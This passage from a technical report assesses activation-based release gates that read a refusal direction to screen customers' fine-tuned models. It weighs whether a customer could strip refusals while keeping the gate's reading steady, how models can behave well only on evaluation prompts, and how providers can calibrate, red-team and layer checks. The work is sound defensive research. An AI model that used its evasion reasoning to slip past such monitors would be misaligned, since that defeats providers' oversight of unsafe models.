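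LoRA differs from Asif and Amiri's method in two ways, since it has no constraint and also alters the model's weights. To isolate the effect of the constraint, they varied its strength within their own method. Without it, attack success was 41%. A moderate constraint lowered this to 12%, and the strongest one they tried lowered it to 7%, the same as in the parent model. The average task score fell from 0.781 without the constraint to 0.749 at the strongest setting. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the constraint, but all these results come from the method's developers, and none of the tests involved an adversary trying to work around it.

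### Using one direction as both constraint and gate

A provider might fine-tune customers' models under a constraint like these and then use the same refusal direction to decide which ones to release. That check would probably be less informative, because the training already pushes every model towards passing it.

In the three-entry example, the parent's refusal score on harmful prompts was 1.5a + b − 4 = 3, where a is the projection and b is a component that the gate doesn't read. Suppose fine-tuning changes a and b independently, and that across many customers' models the changes are normally distributed with mean zero. The table shows how much of the variation in the refusal score comes from the projection for different standard deviations of the two changes. The last column gives the share of models whose score falls below zero, which means they refuse fewer than half of harmful prompts.

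| Case | Spread of a | Spread of b | Variation explained by the projection | Models that mostly comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 0.5 | 90% | 3% |
| Constraint on a, with b unaffected | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8% | Almost none |
| Constraint on a, with larger changes in b | 0.1 | 2 | Under 1% | 7% |

The constraint makes the projection much less informative in the second and third cases, but this matters only in the third. In the second, almost every model still refuses, so the gate has little to detect. In the third, the changes that the constraint prevented in a have reappeared in b, and the gate would pass nearly all the models that comply. A constraint is therefore safe to combine with a gate if it prevents the loss of refusals, but not if it only moves the cause elsewhere.

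Asif and Amiri's measurements look more like the second case. Without the constraint, the size of the projection onto their set of refusal directions fell during training to 68% of the parent model's, and attack success rose from 7% to 41%. With the constraint, the projection fell only to 90%, and attack success rose to 12%.

In their figures, models with similar projections also had similar attack success rates, whether or not training had constrained the projection. When the projection was 93% of the parent model's, attack success was 11% without the constraint and 10% with it. At about 85%, it was 17% both without the constraint and with a weaker one.

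The constraint narrowed the projection's range. A gate with a 10% tolerance would accept every recorded stage of the constrained run, and it would need very precise measurements to distinguish a model at 7% from one at 12%. The inference is therefore only partly right here, because the projection discriminated less between models but wasn't misleading. This evidence comes from one model, Llama-3.1 8B, with several directions constrained at once. Constraining only one direction leaves more room for changes elsewhere.

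ProCon's result on Llama-3 is less reassuring. Du and colleagues report that the constraint reduced how far the refusal direction turned in all three models, yet 62.7% of attacks on Llama-3 still succeeded under the light version. Many of these were jailbreaks. On plainly worded requests from one test set, average harmfulness was 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.64 after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.11 in the parent model. A gate that uses only plain requests might therefore accept this model and miss most of the loss of safety. But Du and colleagues don't report the projections of harmful prompts, so we don't know whether the gate would accept it.

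There is a wider dispute about whether developers should train on the signals they use for oversight at all. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this "the most forbidden technique", arguing that models may learn to evade oversight instead of improving. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents its results as evidence against a blanket ban, since training against updated probes improved behaviour and new probes could still detect harmfulness afterwards.

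That is a reasonable argument for monitors that the provider refits. It doesn't apply to a gate that keeps the parent model's direction, because frozen probes stopped flagging harmful answers in the same experiments. If a provider has used the refusal direction to constrain training, an unchanged reading mainly confirms that the constraint worked. Evidence that the model still refuses has to come from a measurement that the training did not optimise.

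## Whether a customer with only a fine-tuning service could do it

The frozen probes failed against a trainer who could compute the probes' scores and optimise them directly. A customer of a fine-tuning service can usually only upload a file of examples, choose a few settings and call the resulting model. To get past a fixed-direction gate, the customer would have to choose examples that remove refusals and keep the reading steady, without measuring the reading.

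### What each party holds

| | Someone with the weights | Customer of a service | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chooses it | Chooses it | Sees it |
| Training objective | Chooses it | Usually picks one of the provider's methods | Decides what to offer |
| Weights and activations | Sees both | Usually sees neither | Sees both |
| Gate's prompts, layer and tolerance | Has to guess | Has to guess | Knows them |
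| Gate's score | Can estimate it | Learns the verdict at most | Sees it |

Someone with the weights has the most control over the reading but little reason to care about it, because they can run the altered model on their own computers, where there is no gate. The gate matters most when only the provider holds the weights, which is usual for commercial models and can be true of open ones too. Microsoft, for example, doesn't let customers download models they have fine-tuned for its serverless service.

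A customer who sees only the model's answers can't work out the projection from them. In the three-entry example, the refusal score was 1.5a + b − 4, and the gate checks only a. If the customer finds that the fine-tuned model refuses 12% of harmful requests, the score is about −2, so 1.5a + b is about 2. Activations of (4, −4, 0) and (0.67, 1, 0) both give that value. The customer would see the same refusal rate in either case, but the gate would accept the first model, whose gap is still 4, and block the second, whose gap has fallen to 0.67.

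Some services also return the log probabilities that the model assigns to particular tokens. These are more informative than a refusal rate, but they come from the end of the network and combine the effects of every layer.

### Fine-tuning services in 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to create fine-tuning jobs. On 2 July, organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it too. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

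Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. A release gate at OpenAI would therefore soon have no new self-serve models to check.

Microsoft still sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the reasoning model o4-mini, and four open models, including Llama-3.3 70B. GPT-5 was in private preview. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, on the company's blog, davevoutila (2026) promised that existing customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini until at least the end of September 2026. Customers can fine-tune the GPT-4.1 models until Microsoft retires the base models, and can use the fine-tuned versions for another year.

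Customers of these services control little besides the data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least ten examples, a parent model and a training method. The customer then sees the training loss and the share of tokens predicted correctly, and can call the last three checkpoints (saved versions of the model). Microsoft's customers can also set the batch size, learning rate, number of passes through the data and random seed, and they get much the same measurements.

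According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers can similarly choose the data, the number of passes, a learning-rate multiplier and the size of the adapter, the small set of added weights that the service trains. Google Cloud's *Tuning API*, a later reference, lists the same settings. None of these settings lets a customer write a new objective or request activations.

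Reinforcement fine-tuning gives customers some influence over the training objective. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes how the customer defines a grader that scores the model's sampled answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the grader scores only answers, it can't reward a particular projection onto the refusal direction. OpenAI supports this method only on o4-mini. A user's list on OpenAI's forum, *Deprecation notice*, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that model and its fine-tuned versions.

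Thinking Machines, a company that sells access to model training, gives customers much more control. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how its Tinker service lets a customer write the training objective:

1. The server runs the model on the customer's data and returns the log probabilities of chosen tokens.
2. The customer's own program turns them into a loss and calculates how the loss changes with each log probability.
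3. The server uses those values to calculate the change to the weights.

The activations stay on the server. Fireworks AI, another training service, offers a function of the same name that also passes log probabilities to the customer's code. Customers of both companies can therefore set an objective over the model's outputs, but these functions don't give them the activations that a gate reads.

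That restriction gives a gate limited protection, because Thinking Machines fine-tunes open models such as Llama and Qwen. A customer can download the parent model, find a refusal direction with the published method and study it on their own hardware. They can do the same with the open models on Microsoft's list. The provider can still keep secret the prompts, layer and tolerance its gate uses. However, a customer with the equipment to study a model this way can often train it without the service too.

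Amazon's Nova Forge is hard to classify as only a fine-tuning service. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), customers can start from early checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models, mix their data with Amazon's, and run reinforcement learning with reward functions in their own environment. AWS advertises access to checkpoints from all phases of development. If that access includes a copy of the weights, customers can also read the model's activations.

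A checkpoint from before safety training also can't serve as a safe parent. Base models can give a strong reading without refusing, so a customer who started from such a checkpoint might get a normal reading without removing any refusals. Amazon would have to compare the customer's model with a related safety-trained model, and also test whether the customer's model refuses.

### The checks that providers disclose

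Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, the service screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if any of these exceeds a set severity. After training, the service simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful in the same four categories. Customers can't change the thresholds.

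That page names GPT-4o and GPT-4 as the most advanced models available for tuning, so it predates Microsoft's current list. But the newer guide still mentions safety evaluations. When a customer pauses a job, a checkpoint can be deployed only after "safety evaluations are complete".

None of Microsoft's four categories obviously covers malware. A model that had stopped refusing malware requests, but no others, might pass both checks, so a gate that included malware requests in its prompts could be a useful addition.

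OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. OpenAI has a broader list of categories for the finished model and assesses the model's behaviour in 13 of them, including one for advice on illegal acts. It blocks the model if too many test examples fail in any category.

A job log posted to a forum in May 2026 (*refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*) shows a step called "refusals_v3" after training. The name suggests that OpenAI tests refusals specifically, and its documentation describes checks of behaviour, so the step probably tests the model's answers. The log doesn't show how the test is done.

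Amazon also monitors models in use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers for detecting harmful content in prompts and answers, which may cover models customised on Bedrock. Fine-tuning jobs on Bedrock can also fail an automated test of the model's responses. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes similar classifiers for Nova Forge models.

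These companies disclose checks on data, answers and live traffic, but none of the checks described here reads activations. In its post about AMS, Google recommends an activation scan to other developers but does not disclose running one on its customers' models. A provider might keep such a check secret, so the lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that none exists.

The documented services also let customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, so a gate should always compare the result with the original safety-trained parent. If the gate instead allowed a 10% drop from the previous version each time, three rounds could lower the gap to 0.9³, or 73% of the original, without triggering a block. The gate also has to measure every checkpoint a customer can deploy, since an earlier one may be less safe than the last.

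Some customers have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. AWS lets organisations with approved uses adjust Amazon Nova's moderation for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, while controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed (*Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). If a provider allowed similar changes through fine-tuning, a lower reading could result from a change it had approved, and the gate would need a different reference for those customers.

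### What the customer knows about the gate

Most customers would not know that the gate exists. Some want a model that answers everything, and many more want a better summariser or coding assistant. For all these customers, the false-pass rate is how often ordinary training removes refusals and happens to leave the reading within tolerance.

Knowing about the gate helps a customer only if they can use that knowledge to choose better training examples. Even if they know that the provider reads a refusal direction, they still have to predict how a set of examples will change activations at an unknown layer on unknown prompts, and they can't check the prediction if the parent model is closed. Studying an open model might suggest what to try, but the results probably wouldn't carry over reliably, because models differed in the earlier experiments.

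Customers who learn whether their model passed the gate can adjust it and try again. OpenAI and Microsoft already tell customers which categories a model failed in their other checks, and OpenAI suggests using this information to choose what to retrain. Such feedback helps honest customers whose models were blocked by mistake, but it also helps dishonest customers evade the checks.

A verdict is still far less informative than the scores and gradients in the frozen-probe experiments. A customer would get one yes or no after a job that takes minutes or hours. If the service runs several checks and reports only that the model failed, the customer doesn't learn whether the gate was responsible.

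Repeated attempts can nevertheless make a rare false pass likely. If each fine-tuned model without refusals has an independent chance q of passing, the chance that at least one of n models passes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 2%, one attempt usually fails, but at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 33% of the time, and at least one of 50 succeeds 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since similar data tend to produce similar models, and a customer who learns from each verdict may improve. Even so, a provider can't treat the false-pass rate for one model as the rate for one customer. This also applies to customers who know nothing about the gate and keep retraining until a model is deployed.

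### The case that a customer could succeed

The claim that a customer could remove refusals and pass the gate with data alone has four premises:

1. Some weights remove refusals and keep the reading within the gate's tolerance.
2. Training on examples alone can reach such weights.
3. The customer can find suitable examples without seeing the reading.
4. Those examples pass the provider's data filter.

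The claim is plausible, but none of the studies discussed so far tests it as a whole. There is good evidence that such weights exist, but much weaker evidence that a customer could reach them reliably.

A gate that reads one number constrains a model with billions of weights very little, so some weights probably satisfy the first premise. Wollschläger and colleagues found interventions that lowered refusals and hardly changed the reading on the ordinary direction. An ablation is equivalent to a change in the weights, so their result implies that some weights would partly remove refusals and leave that reading almost unchanged. It doesn't imply that fine-tuning on anyone's data would produce those weights.

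Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way makes the training examples more likely, and it can easily remove refusals if nothing checks the data or the resulting model. Stanford HAI's brief describes researchers doing this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. They supplied only training data and had no access to the weights. Their result shows a change in the model's behaviour but doesn't include a measurement of a refusal direction.

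In the studies that measured activations, ordinary training usually changed them. A gate with a 10% tolerance would have blocked Asif and Amiri's unconstrained model and both of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's task-only models. The refusal direction also rotated a long way in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*.

In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, the runs that kept the reading steady also trained the model to match its parent's output scores. A customer who can only upload examples can't add that objective, and those runs didn't increase harmful compliance. The experiment therefore gives no example of data alone producing a false pass. It also doesn't suggest that a service is safer if it trains only a small set of added weights, as Microsoft's does, because models in the experiment were trained that way and still lost many refusals.

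DarkIdol is evidence that a customer could do it, because it suggests that deliberate effort may not be needed. But its maker had the parent model's weights and didn't publish the training method, so it isn't known whether a customer could have produced the same model with examples alone.

Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning result is more direct evidence, because they trained the model on examples alone and the harmfulness reading barely changed. The same training might well get past a gate whose direction mostly encodes harmfulness. If the direction mostly encodes refusal, the other experiments suggest the reading would usually fall. The second premise therefore depends heavily on what the provider's direction measures, which the provider can test but the customer can't.

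Whether a customer could do it also depends on how much they want to reduce refusals. In Asif and Amiri's unconstrained run, attack success had already risen slightly while the reading was still within 10% of the parent's. A customer who wants a slightly more compliant model may therefore get one past a 10% tolerance through ordinary training, without having to find unusual weights. A near-total loss of refusals with such a small change in the reading would be much harder to explain as ordinary drift.

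A customer who can't see the monitor's reading could still get a single false pass through luck or repeated attempts. To get false passes reliably, the customer would need a way to predict the reading from the fine-tuning data, and the frozen-probe results don't provide one.

The data filter is the least reliable of the obstacles. The harmless tasks that made Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models more compliant contain nothing that a filter for harmful content should reject. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) says that deliberately harmful training sets can also look innocuous.

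However, the premises about training and the filter must both hold for the same data. The harmful examples in Zhao and colleagues' experiment are the kind that a filter is designed to catch. The harmless examples in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment would probably pass the filter, but the gate would have blocked the resulting models. Neither experiment provides data that would pass the filter and produce a model that passes the gate.

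Even then, a model that passed the gate might not get into service. OpenAI and Microsoft test the answers of fine-tuned models, and a model that complied with nearly all harmful requests would probably fail. This is a good reason not to replace such a test with a gate.

A model could also pass both kinds of test by behaving differently on prompts the provider doesn't use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* describes models that look benign in evaluation and reveal dangerous capabilities only under conditions known to the customer. On the provider's prompts, such a model could refuse normally and give a normal reading, so the customer wouldn't need to keep the reading steady while the model complied. An activation gate has no inherent advantage over a test of answers here, because both run on prompts the provider chose in advance.

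## How a provider can test the gate and what to add to it

A provider can measure how often its gate passes an unsafe model. It has the parent model's weights, so it can fine-tune as many copies as its budget allows and compare the gate's reading of each copy with that copy's answers.

### Calibrating the tolerance

Calibration starts with a collection of fine-tuned models whose behaviour the provider has tested. They should resemble the models that customers' jobs produce, with the same parent, the same training methods and a similar range of tasks. The collection needs plenty of models that have lost refusals, including some that lost them after training on harmless data. It also needs models that refuse more than the parent, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado showed with their replay models that these can cause false alarms.

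A model's measured safety depends on which requests the provider tests it on. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) scored eight public relatives of the chat model Llama-3.2 1B. On general harmful requests, they ranged from 17.5 points worse than the chat model to 6.2 points better. One of them, CyberXP_Agent, was 2.0 points worse on those requests but 16.2 points better at resisting cyber misuse. A provider that cares about malware therefore has to calibrate on malware requests too.

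The provider then plots each model's harmful compliance against its reading and decides how much compliance is too much, for example 10 percentage points more than the parent's. Any tolerance for the reading then divides the models into correct decisions, false passes and false alarms. The table shows an example with 200 models, 50 of them unsafe. The counts are invented, but the intervals are calculated from them.

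| Tolerance on the gap | False passes (of 50) | 95% interval | False alarms (of 150) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 (4%) | 0.5% to 14% | 45 (30%) | 23% to 38% |
| 10% | 5 (10%) | 3% to 22% | 18 (12%) | 7% to 18% |
| 20% | 12 (24%) | 13% to 38% | 7 (5%) | 2% to 9% |

Even 200 models leave a lot of uncertainty. If the gate had passed none of the 50 unsafe models, its true false-pass rate could still be almost 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the provider would need to test about 300 unsafe models and find no false passes.

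Smaller collections give less reliable results. When Messenger left out one of 14 models at a time, the recalculated pass threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 standard deviations. The 10 correct results out of 14 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 42% to 92%.

The provider should also set the tolerance on one group of models and report the error rates on another. It should count training runs rather than checkpoints, since several checkpoints from one run are nearly the same model. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 468 test checkpoints from only 36 runs in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, so they resampled whole runs to calculate their confidence intervals.

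### A test by people who try to pass

Calibrating the gate on ordinary fine-tuned models gives the false-pass rate only for customers who aren't trying to get past it. Suppose 1% of the training sets that remove refusals also leave the reading steady. A customer who picks a refusal-removing set at random has a 1% chance of passing, but one who can recognise the sets that leave the reading steady will pass the same gate nearly every time.

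For this reason, results on accidental loss of safety don't apply to deliberate attempts to pass the gate, and the test set must include models from a team that is trying to pass it. The team should be independent of the people who built the gate, because the builders are likely to test for the failures they already had in mind.

The provider should give the team the same access and verdicts that a customer gets. In a second round, it could also tell the team how the gate works, to find out how much of the protection depends on secrecy. Both rounds need a fixed number of jobs, because more attempts produce more passes. The provider should keep the training sets and models in a closed environment and deploy none of the models.

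For each model, the provider records the gate's reading and how often the model complies with harmful prompts that the team hasn't seen. The provider must also check that the answers are usable, since a model that responds with nonsense has lost its refusals without becoming dangerous. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, for example, an automated judge counted empty, truncated and unrelated answers as failed attacks.

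A comparison group makes the result much easier to interpret. The same team could train 30 models to comply with harmful requests without regard to the gate, and another 30 that are also meant to pass it. If the gate accepts 3 of the first group and 12 of the second, the effort to pass it probably explains the difference. If it accepts 12 of each, the gate is bad at detecting lost refusals even in models that weren't meant to pass it.

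The provider should decide before the test what result would count against the gate. A reasonable rule is that the gate fails if the team produces even one model that passes it while giving usable answers to most harmful requests, and the same thing happens when the provider repeats the training with another random seed. A borderline pass that can't be repeated would be weaker evidence against the gate.

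Even if the team gets nothing past the gate in 50 jobs, its chance of success per job could still be almost 6%, and another team may know methods that the first did not. The provider would also have to repeat the test when it changes the parent model or offers a new training method.

### Extracting the direction again

The simplest addition to the gate is to extract the refusal direction from each fine-tuned model and compare it with the parent model's. This would have caught at least two of the models trained on harmful data in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, whose harmfulness direction turned by about 70°.

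But Du and colleagues found that ordinary training also turns the refusal direction, so a strict limit would block many honest customers. Han and Takahashi found that the cosine was only weakly related to the loss of safety in public fine-tuned models, and a cosine near 1 did not mean the loss was small. They advise against using such geometry to decide whether to deploy a model.

A careful check would search again for the layer and token position, since *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* found that both can move. It could also ablate the new direction, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did, to see whether the model's refusals depend on it. Asif and Amiri re-extract a whole set of refusal directions and compare the space they span with the parent model's. This could reveal a change that leaves one direction in place.

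Fitting a new harmfulness probe is a poor substitute for any of these. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, new probes on three fine-tuned models separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers, yet the models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in one test.

### Several directions at once

Nghiem and colleagues monitored seven directions to detect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully far outside that task. The directions stand for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

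To find each direction, the team ran the parent with system prompts that express the trait and with others that contradict it, and took the difference in means. They then kept the directions fixed. At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations from 115 neutral prompts and calculated how far the average had moved along each direction:

Δs = d · (h − h₀)

Here d is the direction for one trait, h is the fine-tuned model's mean activation, and h₀ is the parent's. A regression model, fitted separately for each parent, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

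The main test covered four parent models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three training datasets that the team had not used for calibration. The best version of the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%, 95% interval 0.4% to 3.6%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%, 95% interval 0.4% to 4.4%). Its AUROC was 0.989.

Monitors that used a single reading did worse. One that tracked a direction for an "evil" persona missed only 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe ones. Another, which reduced the seven changes to the one combination that varied most, missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. The choice of directions mattered as well as their number, since a monitor using seven random directions missed 43.9%.

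Another experiment supports looking at the pattern of the changes as well as their size. The team trained each parent model on two sets of answers to the same questions about extreme sports, one dangerous and one harmless. In Llama, the harmless answers produced 72% as much movement as the dangerous ones, but only 21% as much predicted misalignment.

These results are impressive, but they don't measure refusal. The team excluded refused answers when it calculated the misalignment rate, so the monitor predicts how often a model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions. It could miss a model that has stopped refusing malware requests but remains pleasant and honest about everything else.

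The calibration was also fragile. The team calibrated the monitor on LoRA training, and it missed about 21.5% of the dangerous checkpoints when training updated all the weights instead. It still ranked these checkpoints well, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, so the threshold was the main problem. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4% afterwards. Removing most of the strongly harmful datasets from the calibration raised the miss rate to 68.0%. The team did not test deliberate evasion.

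### The probability of opening with a refusal

A provider can also check how likely the model is to begin its answer with a refusal. This probability reflects changes in every layer. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* measures it by adding up the probabilities of 22 complete refusal openings. This takes more computation than reading a single activation, but the model doesn't have to generate any answers.

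After harmful fine-tuning, the values fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. These ranges don't overlap, so the check would have caught all five models in that experiment. The check also measures something closer to refusal than the gate does.

However, a model can open with a refusal and then provide the harmful content anyway. The same team trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, on a different harmful dataset and grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability of an opening refusal:

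| Probability of an opening refusal | Requests | Refused at first, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

The average probability is between 0.66 and 0.90, depending on where the values fall within their groups. The parent's average was 0.86 on another set of requests, so this model might have passed the check even though 83 of its 110 answers went on to harmful content. How well the check works depends heavily on the customer's training data, so a provider should calibrate it on several kinds of data.

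### Answers to unpublished prompts

The most direct check is to generate complete answers to harmful requests and grade them. This covers every layer and also detects answers that start as refusals but then comply. Messenger's behavioural test of 20 requests took two to three minutes per model, compared with 10 to 40 seconds for the activation scan. Both are short compared with a fine-tuning job that takes hours, so the behavioural test's slower speed is not a strong objection to it.

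A useful test needs more than 20 requests. A model that complies with 5% of harmful requests has a 36% chance of refusing all 20, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. With 200 requests, the chance that it refuses all of them is under 0.01%. The provider also needs harmless requests that look suspicious to measure over-refusal.

The prompts should be unpublished, because a developer can train a model to refuse the requests in a public benchmark. Messenger argues this but doesn't measure how much difference unpublished prompts make. The provider should also replace some prompts from time to time, since customers learn a little from every verdict.

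Secrecy doesn't solve the problem of models that behave well unless someone asks in a particular way. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, assembled eight models with deliberately harmful fine-tuning and five with benign fine-tuning. An AI agent that could only run a public benchmark of 330 harmful prompts detected 19.4% of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

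That figure would be too pessimistic for a model like DarkIdol, which complies with plainly worded requests. Egler and colleagues chose attacks that are hard to detect, and some of their models appeared fairly safe when asked directly. New prompts in the same plain style would probably have missed those models too.

### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues therefore let the agent read and summarise the training data, query both the parent and the fine-tuned model, run code, and adapt the benchmark to test its hypotheses. The agent then gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, without any special training.

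With all the tools, the auditing agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. It identified each of the eight attacks in at least some audits, even though content filters had missed the training data. A provider can run such an agent without access to activations, so the agent and the gate have different weaknesses.

The 1% false-alarm rate is much less certain than it looks. The team audited each of the 13 models 20 times. Five of the models were benign, so the rate reflects one false alarm in 100 audits. If those audits were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The uncertainty is larger than that because repeated audits of the same model are not independent.

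The detection rate also depends on that one audit. When the team allowed no false alarms, detection with the full set of tools fell to 6.2%. A smaller set, without code or summaries, was steadier, detecting 45.3% with no false alarms and 47.7% at a 1% false alarm rate. Another version ran ten audits and passed the results to a further agent, which made the final decision. It detected 49.4% with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the two models.

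Some false alarms were partly justified. A benign model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little available training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Attacks are hardest for the agent to detect when the training data contain no hint of them. The team tried and failed to distract the agent through the training data, but expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

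They also suggest giving such agents access to a model's internals. A provider could give the agent the gate's reading as one more piece of evidence. The provider then wouldn't have to block a customer on the reading alone.

### Probes on live requests

A provider can also monitor requests after it releases a model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud et al., 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for models that customers have trained to handle harmful requests in encoded text. To measure false alarms, it also includes models trained on ordinary tasks.

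Their probe reads the last token's activation at layer 32 of Llama-3.1 70B and estimates whether the text is harmful. They trained one probe on activations from several fine-tuned models, both harmful and benign, instead of only the parent's. Its accuracy was 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% on three encodings absent from its training data. OpenAI's moderation filter detected almost none of the encoded text, and a separate AI model instructed to look for it detected between 46% and 100%, depending on the encoding.

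The probe's accuracy on the benign models was at least 99.6%, but at that rate it could still make up to 4,000 errors in a million requests. The provider would have to calibrate the threshold on real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer than in a benchmark.

The experiment also gives a reason to monitor more than one direction. Youstra and colleagues removed the direction the probe had found, fitted another probe on what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 directions identified harmful text almost perfectly, and directions up to about the 300th still did better than chance. But a direction that identifies harmful text does not necessarily affect the model's behaviour.

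Like Latent Guard, the probe can screen requests but can't show whether a fine-tuned model is safe to release. Youstra and colleagues didn't test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

### Which checks would catch models A and B

Model A keeps the parent's activations at the gate's layer, but its later layers use the projection less. Model B loses its refusals through changes to a component that the gate doesn't read.

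| Check | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-direction gate | No | No |
| Cosine of the new direction with the parent's | No | Yes, at 0.62 |
| Adding the parent's direction to harmless prompts | Yes | No |
| Several directions, read on harmful prompts at the gate's layer | No | If one of them includes b |
| Trait-space monitoring on neutral prompts at the gate's layer | No | Probably not |
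| Probability of opening with a refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Answers to the provider's own prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing agent | Probably | Probably |
| Probe on live requests | Doesn't test the model | Doesn't test the model |

Trait-space monitoring would probably miss model B because B differs from its parent only on harmful prompts, and the monitor uses neutral ones. Output checks catch both models because each complies with 88% of plainly worded harmful requests.

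### When misuse is rare

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if few customers are malicious. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious and that the provider audits all of them with Egler and colleagues' agent. At a detection rate of 56.2%, it catches 5 or 6 of the malicious jobs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 innocent ones. Only about 5% of the flags are right:

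5.6 / (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 0.05

The share of flags that are right depends strongly on the false-alarm rate. At 0.03%, the bottom of the interval above, about 65% would be right, and at 5.4% only about 1% would be. The share also depends on how common misuse is. With 100 malicious jobs instead of 10, about 36% of the flags would be right at the original rates.

A flag raises the chance that a job is malicious from 0.1% to about 5%, and reviewing the 106 flagged jobs is far easier than reviewing all 10,000. But a flag alone is a poor basis for banning a customer or blocking a model. The provider can do the same calculation for the gate once it has measured the gate's error rates.

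A customer who means no harm can still end up with an unsafe model. The calculation counts flagging that model as a false alarm, but a provider that wants to keep unsafe models out of service would count it as a success. Detecting malicious customers and detecting unsafe models therefore need separate error rates. Harmless data that weaken refusals may well produce more unsafe models than malicious customers do.

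### Combining the checks

Blocking a model when any check fails lowers the rate of false passes and raises the rate of false alarms. If the checks make independent errors, a model gets through only when every check misses it, so the miss rates multiply. A safe model goes into service only if every check passes it. For checks with miss rates m₁, m₂, … and false-alarm rates f₁, f₂, …:

false passes = m₁ × m₂ × …

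false alarms = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) …

The table applies this to three checks that each catch 70% of unsafe models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. It again assumes 10 unsafe models among 10,000.

| Rule for blocking | Unsafe models caught | Safe models blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 7.0 | 500 | 1.4% |
| Any of three checks fails | 9.7 | 1,425 | 0.7% |
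| At least two fail | 7.8 | 72 | 10% |
| All three fail | 3.4 | 1 | 73% |

Requiring two failures before blocking a model catches more unsafe models here than one check alone, and it blocks far fewer safe ones. Blocking on any failure catches nearly all the unsafe models but stops one safe customer in seven.

Real checks rarely make independent errors. For example, three activation readings at the same layer would all miss model A. If the three checks in the table all missed the same models, blocking on any failure would let through 30% of the unsafe models, instead of the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. A provider therefore gains most from checks that measure different things, such as the gate, complete answers and the training data. It should measure the combined error rates on its calibration models instead of multiplying each check's separate rate.

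Testing answers only when the gate raises an alarm can save money, but it misses more unsafe models than testing every model. Suppose the gate catches 70% of unsafe models, the test of answers catches 90%, and their errors are independent. If the provider runs both on all models and blocks any that fail either one, it misses 3% of the unsafe models. If it tests only the models that the gate flags, it misses 37%: the 30% that pass the gate and are never tested, and the 7% that the gate flags but the test misses.

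A provider would do better to test every model's answers and block the models that clearly fail. If the gate or another activation check flags a model that passed, the provider can run a longer test or an audit before deciding whether to block it. The gate then adds some protection against unsafe models that the first test missed, and a false alarm delays the customer's model instead of blocking it.
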